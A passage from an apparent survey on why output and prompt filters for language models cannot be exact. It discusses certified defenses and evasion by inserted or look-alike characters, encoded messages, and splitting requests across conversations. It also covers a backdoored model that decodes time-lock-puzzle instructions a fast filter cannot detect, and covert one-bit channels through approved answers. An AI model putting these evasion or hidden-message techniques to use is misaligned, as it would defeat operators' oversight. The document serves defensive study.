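Every certificate depends on how the classifier labels the original text. Llama 2 missed 8% of the AdvBench prompts, so erase-and-check gave no guarantee for those prompts, and an attacker could send them unchanged. Erase-and-check also gives no guarantee when an attacker replaces a Latin a with a Cyrillic а or rewords the request. Randomised deletion covers replacements, but only up to the same small number of edits.

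A guarantee against several inserted tokens may not cover even one inserted character, because that character can change how the tokeniser splits the word. If an attacker writes "fed-ora" and the hyphen becomes its own token, erase-and-check deletes it, joins the remaining tokens into text and gives the filter "fedora", so the guarantee holds. But if the attacker writes "fedxora", the tokeniser might produce "fed", "xor" and "a". Deleting any of these tokens also removes letters of the original word, so no shortened version contains "fedora".

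Counting edits by word, as CERT-ED does, partly solves this problem. "Fedxora" counts as one replaced word, however many characters the attacker inserts into it. A certificate for six word edits covers six such changes. Inserting spaces takes more edits per word. Turning "hat" into "h a t" takes three, one replacement and two insertions. An attacker who inserts characters into every word of a 200-word message makes at least 200 edits.

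An operator could instead treat characters as the tokens. A prompt of 30 tokens might have 120 characters, so erase-and-check would need 288,100 checks instead of 4,525 to cover three scattered insertions. Random deletion would leave the classifier with barely legible text. At a deletion rate of 90%, all six letters of "fedora" survive in only one copy in a million, so the classifier would have to classify texts in which almost no word is intact.

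These methods may be most practical when combined with cleaning. A filter can delete invisible characters, then run erase-and-check on the rest with d = 1. For a cleaned prompt of 120 characters, this takes only 120 extra checks. The combined guarantee covers unlimited invisible padding plus one visible inserted character, such as the x in "hxat". As with any such guarantee, some false positives are unavoidable. If the classifier flags a message about a "hat", the filter must also block the same message about "heat".

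## Rules about meaning that string patterns cannot enforce

A policy on form bans strings, such as every text that contains "hat" as a substring. A policy on meaning or effect bans texts for what they convey to a reader or cause to happen, such as every text that tells someone to buy a hat. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call these syntactic and semantic constraints in *LLM Censorship*. Operators often write a policy on form to enforce one on meaning, but inserted characters are one reason a text can violate one policy and not the other.

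### When an exact guard exists

Whether a policy can have an exact guard, one with no missed detections or false positives, depends on whether the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text, whether the policy bans it. The algorithm must always finish, but it may take as long as it needs.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can emit every possible string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is immediate, since the guard can simply run the algorithm. For the other, suppose someone has an exact guard, which may look at the prompt as well as the output. To find out whether the policy bans a text w:

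1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces w. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
2. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.

The guard's verdict is correct, so these two steps are an algorithm that decides the policy.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a table of corrections would make it exact, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Randomising the guard does not help, because every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

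Bans on a list of phrases, or on any regular set of phrasings, are decidable because a machine with finitely many states can check a text in one pass. The same is true of subsequence rules, gap limits and rules that delete junk characters first. Decidable policies also include many that string patterns cannot enforce. For example, no finite-state filter can recognise balanced brackets, but a short program can do so by counting them.

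### What a program will do

Suppose a policy forbids a model from writing any program that would delete a file. This policy is undecidable, and the proof uses the halting problem, the task of telling, for any program, whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

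For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q with no outside effects and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if Q finishes, so an exact guard against file deletion would solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to every policy that judges programs only by their actions and forbids some programs but not all. This is a version of Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953.

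The proof relies on programs that can run for an unlimited time. A policy against programs that delete a file within their first million steps is decidable, because the guard can run each program for a million steps and check whether it deletes a file.

An operator can also enforce the original policy exactly by monitoring the program as it runs and stopping it just before it deletes anything. This monitor stops a deletion command even if the sender wrote it as "deXlete" to get it past a filter. The monitor needs a complete list of harmful actions and must be able to observe and stop each one. It loses its advantage when the harm comes from someone reading a text, because it must then judge the text before delivery, as a guard does.

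Amer and colleagues also show that a policy against messages that lead a recipient to act harmfully is undecidable, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and they note that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. Dougherty goes further, arguing from Rice's theorem that automated content moderation cannot give total guarantees. The theorem supports this claim for texts that a computer will run, but it does not apply to ordinary sentences, such as one about a hat.

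### Outputs of limited length

Real models stop at some maximum length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite. A table could list all of them, so an exact guard always exists in principle.

There are about 10¹⁴¹⁵ strings of 1,000 letters, so nobody could write such a table, although a much shorter program might classify texts the same way. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the exact guard for it. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, since one could check any text by building the guard for its length. The proof does not rule out an exact guard for a particular limit or show that such a guard would be slow.

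### The list and what its author meant

The standard matching machine enforces a ban on the substring "hat" exactly. Passing "h-a-t" follows this rule and violates only the policy that the list's author had in mind. Better matching software cannot fix this mismatch, so the author has to change the list or the rule.

A subsequence filter also enforces its own policy exactly. That policy is closer to the author's intention only in catching insertions, because look-alikes and rewording still get through. It also bans texts the author never meant to ban, such as "The bus was late."

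Undecidability does not explain why a word list misses "h-a-t". Suppose the list's author wants to ban texts of up to 1,000 characters in which most members of a fixed panel of readers would find the word "hat". If each reader's answers are fixed, the set of banned texts is finite, so it has an exact guard. But nobody can write the set down without showing the panel every text. Amer and colleagues take the policy as given and treat how to specify it as a separate question.

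Developers train a classifier on examples of what people do and do not want to block, so the training is directed at the intended policy, but nobody can describe exactly which texts the classifier blocks. The operator of a word list knows exactly what it blocks, but also knows that this doesn't quite match the intended policy.

### Recipients who can decode a message

A policy on meaning may also depend on who receives the text. Glukhov and colleagues require a policy that forbids a text to also forbid every encoded version the recipient can decode. They assume the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and the filter does not know which encodings the user can reverse. They prove that, under these conditions, the policy must permit every output or none, even when outputs have a maximum length.

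To prove this, suppose the policy permits x and forbids y. Some reversible encoding turns y into x, so the model may have produced x by encoding y, and the user may know how to decode it. The policy must then forbid x as well, which is a contradiction. For example, two people could agree that "The bus was late." stands for "I bought the hat." A filter cannot determine from the sentence alone which meaning the recipient will take.

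This is consistent with the fact that exact guards exist for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues point out that those guards enforce a fixed set of strings, whereas the policy here depends on what the recipient knows.

The proof allows an encoding designed around the particular texts x and y. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually doesn't know in advance what the model will output or what the filter will pass, so the attacker needs an encoding that works on any text. Such an encoding often produces output that looks nothing like ordinary language, so a filter could block it, though it would also wrongly block some things like serial numbers. The proof also covers only filters that check the output alone. A filter that also checks the prompt may detect the user's instructions for encoding the answer, although predicting what complicated instructions will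 do can be as hard as predicting what a program will do.

A user can also request harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. If three answers consist of "h", "a" and "t", a substring or subsequence filter that checks one answer at a time will not detect "hat". A subsequence filter could track how much of the word has appeared across answers, but it would then block almost every user, since short words soon turn up by chance. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a user who knows which letters to request already knows the word. The method is more useful to someone who knows how the pieces fit together but cannot make them.

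One possible remedy is to list permitted outputs instead of forbidden ones. The model's output must follow one of a small set of approved templates, such as a meeting request with slots for the names, date and time. If an attacker gets an extra character inserted into a template's fixed wording, the output no longer matches and the filter blocks it. The slot contents still need a separate check.

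If a filter allows only outputs that match approved templates, the operator can inspect every template in advance, and an encoded message is very unlikely to match one by chance. But the filter also blocks most of the useful things a model could say. Even a short list of approved answers doesn't stop every leak, because a model can use two permitted answers to send a message one bit at a time. For example, at five bits per letter, it can spell "hat" in fifteen yes-or-no answers.

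### Filters with less time than the model

Even if an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model behind it. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that an attacker can cause to produce harmful outputs, using prompts that such a filter can hardly distinguish from innocent ones.

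The construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the maker chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33. The solver has to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but the maker knows the two primes and can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 4. The maker then needs only two squarings to compute 2⁴ = 16.

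With very large primes, nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the solver. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The attacker encrypts an instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key, so that the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random data. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random data to make choices such as "big" or "large". If it uses the attacker's data instead, the prompt looks as ordinary as any other. The specially built model recovers the data from the word choices, solves the puzzle, and decrypts and follows the instruction, but the filter does not have time to solve the puzzle.

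No substring or subsequence rule could help here, because the prompt is not an altered version of a banned text. Filters that rewrite prompts may not help either. Ball and colleagues extend the result to them using watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide an instruction so that it survives an efficient filter limited to those edits.

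The result about fast prompt filters rests on three assumptions:

- The puzzle really is slow to solve. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The innocent prompts vary enough to have room for the hidden data.
- The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that if it were not, the operator could use the filter's computing power to build a trusted replacement for the model.

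They also prove versions that defeat any polynomial-time filter, but in these the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key.

In *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem concerns a new, malicious model built around an existing one. It does not show that anyone can attack a given, honestly trained model in this way, and it does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a reason not to dismiss the result, but a model is unlikely to learn to recover and solve hidden puzzles by accident, so the theorem matters most to an operator who does not trust whoever built the model.

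For filters on outputs, Ball and colleagues prove a similar result that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here they construct the standard of harm as well as the model, so that a text counts as harmful because of what is hidden in it. They point out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A visible banned word is usually easy to recognise, but the long-term effect of a complicated business plan may not be.

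### Average error and attackers who choose the text

The decidability results set no minimum on a filter's average error. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed distribution of texts, some guard blocks every forbidden text and blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. Some finite set of texts accounts for all but a tiny share of the traffic, and the guard passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else. The set would be far too large to compile for ordinary messages, so the design is impractical, but the result proves that an undecidable policy can still have a very accurate guard.

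An average error rate describes texts from a particular source, such as last month's messages. Suppose that one in every 10,000 messages that mention a hat has something between the letters of "hat". A substring filter for "hat" then misses 0.01% of these messages. An attacker who knows this types "h-a-t" every time, and the filter misses all of that attacker's messages.

An attacker who doesn't know the filter's weakness can search for it. Suppose each altered version of a banned text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a classifier, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 5,000 versions then has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes, and is unlikely to run out of versions to try. If the classifier always gives the same result for the same text, the successful version will also pass the next time.

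Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss. Let α be the share of uses from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden text past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such a text causes. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For example, if one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $2,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, or $1 million over a million uses. Raising the filter's accuracy on ordinary messages from 99% to 99.99% does not change α, σ, or λ.

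A certificate can lower σ for edits within its limit. Glukhov and colleagues recommend established security measures, such as controlling which users and programs can access which tools and data. These can lower α and λ without changing the filter.

A filter that determined attackers can evade may still be worth running. Suppose 1,000 banned messages arrive, 980 from people who make no effort to disguise them and 20 from determined attackers. If the filter catches 95% of the undisguised messages and none of the attackers', 69 get through. The filter prevents 93% of the harm if every message is equally harmful, but only 31% if each attacker's message does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A simple filter is therefore much more useful against spam or casual rudeness than where a single message that gets through can do great harm.

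Amer and colleagues advise against requiring that a system never produce something defined by its meaning. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker instead. For the word "hat", an operator might require the filter to miss at most one in 1,000 ordinary mentions, catch the word with any number of invisible characters inserted, and block at most one in 1,000 innocent messages. An engineer can test whether the filter meets each of these requirements, and can prove that it meets the one about invisible characters.
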